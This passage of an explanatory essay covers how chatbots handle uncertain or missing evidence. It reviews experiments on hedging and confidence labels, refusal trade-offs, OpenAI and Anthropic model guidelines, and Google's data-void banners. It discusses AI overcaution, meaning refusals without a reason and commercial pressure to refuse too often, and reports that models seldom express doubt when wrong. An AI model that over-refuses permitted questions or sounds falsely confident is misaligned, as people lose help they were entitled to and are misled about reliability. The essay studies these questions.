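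The last column of the table is an estimate, based on the published averages, of how often people ended up with the AI's answer when that answer was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 60% |
| AI, personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 52% |
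| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 34% |

Personal hedges reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. They did not make people reject right answers, which all three AI groups accepted about 95% of the time or more. Even without AI, people gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time, so roughly half of the 67% would probably have happened anyway.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not work by marking out the bad answers. In the group with personal hedges, people answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it did not. Most likely, a few hedges made people warier of the whole system. That wariness helps when the system is wrong half the time, but it could do harm when the system is nearly always right.

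Impersonal hedges have a weaker effect, which is awkward for evidence gaps, where they can be more accurate. For the thyroid question, "it's not clear" correctly suggests that nobody knows, while "I'm not sure" suggests that somebody else might. The difference in accuracy between the impersonal-hedge group and the group without hedges could be due to chance, but the result is a reason to write "nobody has studied this" instead of a vaguer phrase that readers may skip.

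Personal hedges also lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges had no such effect. This commercial drawback may help to explain why models hedge so little. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models seldom expressed doubt even when they were wrong. When models were told to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The researchers also found that, in the ratings developers use for later training, people marked down text that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on these ratings would learn to sound sure, regardless of how its tests are graded.

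### When doubt does not lead to a better answer

A model's internal probabilities contain more information about its errors than its prose does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured this difference in experiments with 301 people and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers.

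For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

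Steyvers and colleagues had language models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. The researchers estimated this effect afterwards by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to agree, rather than by giving anyone a complete set of matched answers.

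On the multiple-choice questions, people could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't choose the right answer more often. They had only their own knowledge to rely on instead. Across these experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced had been right 39% of the time.

In Kim's experiment, people could search the web, and hedging improved their answers. Together, the two results suggest that a hedge is most useful when the reader has a better source to consult. In an evidence gap, no one has a better source, so a hedge can only help by keeping people from doing things such as cutting a dose or buying a supplement. Neither team measured whether hedges have this effect.

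Newer experiments have tried more precise signals of uncertainty, with modest results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each reasoning step, and others doubtful words highlighted in red. The highlighting made people agree with the AI more. The step scores led people to check fewer outside sources, perhaps because the diagram showing them made the answer seem already checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

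The scores came from different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The highlighting was based on the model's probability for each word, which reflects how predictable the wording is as well as whether the claim is true. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that more information about uncertainty makes people more careful.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, suggests that small confidence labels have little effect on how accurate people think an answer is. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77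 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

One version described the sources in words. For the house plant, the low-confidence answer included "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advised readers to double-check. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in judgements of accuracy between this version and a plain label or percentage. People rated it highest for helping them judge the answer, though by a small margin. But the remark left out how many sources there were, who had written them and whether they were independent. A fuller description, like the one of the four pages by promoters, might do better or might go unread.

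The team's interviews with eight young users revealed a further problem with percentages. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked. Someone who assumes the AI has checked will check less themselves. In an evidence gap, a percentage may not have a clear meaning. If a model gives 70% confidence that a meat-only diet has little effect on levothyroxine, a reader cannot tell whether the figure comes from trials or from a guess.

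The evidence for links to sources is stronger than the evidence for scores. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a pre-registered experiment with 308 people, found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. When a model reasons from related facts, its reasoning is an explanation and could make a poor inference more convincing. The label "this is an inference" should therefore come before the reasoning, and the reasoning should be short.

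### For and against refusing

A refusal avoids giving false authority to a guess. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to an AI that was almost always wrong stopped answering "I don't know" and got fewer questions right. If the AI had declined to answer, many of them would have declined too. In Kim's experiment, people without AI did at least as well as any group with it. They finished faster than the group that saw unhedged answers, and about 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of that group.

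But those medical questions had answers that people could find. If a model refuses to answer a question about an invented supplement, the person will search and find the seller's page. A refusal also withholds the most help where the alternatives are poorest. In KFF's survey, adults with lower incomes used social media for health information more than they used AI, and some of them would presumably go back to it if a model refused to answer.

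We can estimate when refusing does less harm than answering. We score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and waiting 0, and assume people follow the answers they read. If a chatbot is right 40% of the time in an information void, answering scores −0.2 per question on average. Suppose that when it refuses, some people wait and the rest go to a forum that is right 25% of the time, where the average score is −0.5. Refusing is then better only if fewer than 40% of people go to the forum. If the chatbot were right 60% of the time, answering would score +0.2, and refusing would be worse no matter how many people went to the forum.

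These numbers are invented, and the scores treat all mistakes as equally serious. When the question is about a dose, a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right answer does good, which favours refusing, as with the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. The most important unknown is what people do after a refusal. None of these experiments on hedging tested one, so nobody can yet replace the 40% with a real figure.

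Companies have their own reasons to make their models refuse. Kylan Rutherford, the New York University researcher who compared Google with Perplexity, told Siegel Family Endowment that a company gets the blame for its AI's mistakes but no credit for the mistakes it prevents. A chatbot's reply would also be easier to sue over than a list of links, because only the reply is presented as an answer. If this is right, companies will tend to make their models refuse more often than is good for users, because their records don't include people who were refused an answer and then harmed by advice from a forum. Some current models still guess at high rates, so this pressure doesn't always lead to refusals.

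Much of the harm comes from refusals that give no reason. A reply of "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether a rule forbids the answer, the model hasn't learned it, or nobody knows it. The person should look elsewhere in the first two cases, but if nobody knows the answer, they should be suspicious of anyone who offers one. One extra sentence in the refusal would be enough to give the reason.

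A chatbot can also refuse only part of a question. For example, it can decline to give a dose of BPC-157 and still explain that nobody has established one in people.

### Matching the reply to the gap

In an access gap, the chatbot should usually answer, since a refusal leaves the person on the waiting list with no help. Stating uncertainty works best here because the doubt is about something definite, such as which of three conditions fits the symptoms. The chatbot should also ask for missing details, since people in the Oxford study often left out important ones. It must still refer the person for anything that requires an examination or a test, but it should say how urgent the visit is and what to ask for.

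For a coverage gap, the description of sources matters most. The chatbot should tell the parent who asks about Ulvexa that the only two pages about it come from the seller, and that the search found nothing from a regulator, hospital or newspaper. Guerra and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the answers that used or cited their planted pages lacked any such warning. Reasoning from related facts is risky when those facts come from the seller's page. The chatbot should also mention anyone offline who is likely to know, such as a pharmacist or a county clerk.

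When the evidence is missing, a chatbot should say plainly that nobody knows. If there are settled facts close enough to use, it should then reason from them and label this as reasoning. The thyroid question has such facts and a test, but many questions have neither. For an untested peptide, the nearest facts are about rats, and no blood test can show whether a torn tendon would have healed anyway. In such cases, the chatbot should say only what has and hasn't been studied. Referring the user to a specialist may still help with safety, but the chatbot should not suggest that the specialist has the answer.

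Declining outright makes sense when a chatbot cannot find an exact fact or infer it from similar ones, such as a stranger's birthday or a filing deadline. If the chatbot gives a deadline that is even one day late, someone relying on it could miss the real one. The chatbot should instead name the office that sets the deadline and leave out the date.

When a search finds nothing, it is hard for a model to tell why. It can mean that nobody has done the research, that nobody has put it online or that the model searched badly. In the voting studies, many poor answers came from chatbots that had apparently not searched at all. A model should therefore write "I found no study" until it has good grounds for "no study exists", such as a recent review that looked for studies and found none.

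### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new edition has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

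Three of these values apply when evidence is thin. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. For the thyroid question, honesty requires the chatbot to say that no study exists. Human agency is a reason to tell the person about the blood test rather than decide for them. Neither value determines how much the chatbot should infer from facts about coffee and fibre.

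The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that a model answering medical, legal or financial questions should provide information with a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user asks why they get dizzy on standing up. The approved answer names the usual cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists what can bring it on, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. A flat diagnosis counts as a violation. In another example, about buying shares, an answer that only explains that the model is not a licensed adviser also counts as a violation.

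These examples sensibly reject both false authority and empty refusal. But the rule divides questions by whether a professional should answer them and ignores whether anyone can. Doctors understand dizziness on standing very well, but no one has established the right dose of an untested peptide. A model could follow the rule when asked about the peptide, disclaimer included, and still leave the reader believing that a doctor knows the dose.

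A still older edition, from 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged wrong answer ranks above a confident one but below no answer, so a model should not attach "I'm not sure, but" to every guess. However, the ranking assumes that every question has a right answer. In an evidence gap, "nobody knows" is the right answer, but it also seems to count as no answer.

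Anthropic sets out its aims for its Claude models in a constitution, published in its present general form in January 2026. It wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. It also holds that excessive caution has real downsides and is not a safe default, giving as examples refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and adding needless caveats. If Claude declines to help, it should say so, so that people can seek help elsewhere, and should not quietly give a weaker answer.

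The two companies' approaches mostly agree but differ slightly on disclaimers. The October 2025 Spec called for one on every important medical question, while Anthropic warns against needless ones. The thyroid question suggests how to tell a useful disclaimer from a needless one. Telling the user to "ask for a TSH test in six weeks" is part of the answer, while "consult a professional" is nearly useless if it appears under every answer.

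A company's models may not follow its written rules. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, notes that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in practice. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. Thin evidence produces many difficult cases, so examples in which honesty, helpfulness and caution favor different replies would be more useful than easy ones.

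### Warning banners and missing summaries

Search engine companies can also warn people about a void before any model writes an answer. Google has done this with banners above its results. One warned that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. Another appears when nothing matches the search well, and a third appears when results are changing quickly.

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, checked 1.4 million queries for these banners three times over eleven months. They took the queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, almost always the one about poor matches. The low-quality warning appeared on 0.021% of queries (about 300) in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024, and none in September 2024.

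Better search results do not explain why the warning disappeared. The websites' average quality score rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 over the whole period, and many queries that had produced a warning still led to the same kind of sites. Robertson and colleagues conclude that Google may have dropped the warning around August 2024, a few months before a presidential election.

The researchers estimated how many voids had no warning by training a model on the queries and results that Google had flagged and applying it to the rest. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality voids, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 voids across 1.4 million queries. That is 29 to 58 times as many as had the warning. A simpler count based only on website quality gave a similar range. The share for ordinary searches is probably lower, because people who tell others to "look it up" on social media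 often want them to find something in particular.

The warnings were also erratic. In June 2024 the researchers repeated 301 of the flagged queries about every four hours, and no two consecutive rounds produced the same set of warnings, although the search results had barely changed. A search restricted to a single site never produced the low-quality warning, even when that site had the lowest quality score. Anyone who wanted to send people to such a site could therefore avoid the warning by telling them to include its name in the search.

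A warning that appears on one void in thirty may do some harm, because people could take its absence as a good sign. Reliable warnings might still be worth having, since earlier research cited by Robertson and colleagues suggests that warnings in search results generally help people judge poor or biased pages. However, a warning about sources of unknown reputation may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources.

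Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass such warnings on to the chatbots that use them. This would address a weakness in how chatbots describe their sources: a chatbot has only the handful of pages it retrieved, while the search engine has an index of the whole web and can determine whether those pages are the best of thousands or all there is. Given that information, the chatbot could report it in words, which readers may notice more than a coloured box.

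Google's other precaution has been to leave out its AI summary. Rutherford said that Google had a policy of not showing summaries in data voids or on topics related to misinformation, and that the policy was shifting. In NPR's July 2026 test, almost every question about a false story produced a summary, which is consistent with that shift.

When a search engine withholds a summary, the user may never notice the refusal. They get the ordinary results with no explanation, and in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, those results made people more likely to believe false stories when the search led into a void. Perplexity did less damage than Google in voids, so Rutherford reasonably argues that withholding summaries removes help where people need it most. The argument is weaker for Google's own summaries, which left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did in NPR's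 test. A short summary stating how little the search found would be better than either withholding summaries or showing them as usual, and it would be accurate for most voids.

### Publishing the missing page

Publishing reliable information is a more lasting remedy than warnings, which leave the void in place. Full Fact's before-and-after tests suggest that this often works for coverage gaps. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, and that governments and others support journalism and research on subjects the media neglect. Search companies are well placed to choose the subjects because they can see what people ask and how poor the results are. A method like Robertson's could produce a list of several thousand.

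No organisation can write about everything, and a fact-check can bring an obscure claim to people who would otherwise never have seen it. So it makes sense to start with questions that many people already ask and that could lead to injury if answered wrongly.

Closing an evidence gap takes research, but a page can report that the gap exists. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, publishes "empty reviews", which record that a thorough search found no eligible studies. These may disappoint a doctor who wants guidance, but they let a chatbot write "no study exists" instead of "I found no study" and cite something other than a seller's page.

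For the thyroid question, a patients' charity or a pharmacists' association could do this in a single paragraph saying that no trial has tested the diet, that these foods and tablets are known to matter, and that a TSH test will show whether the dose is still right. The page should use the words that people on the diet use, including "carnivore diet", because a page about "very low-carbohydrate eating patterns" might never come up when they search. It would also need a date and someone to revise it, or it could go out of date like the election pages that still list an old deadline.
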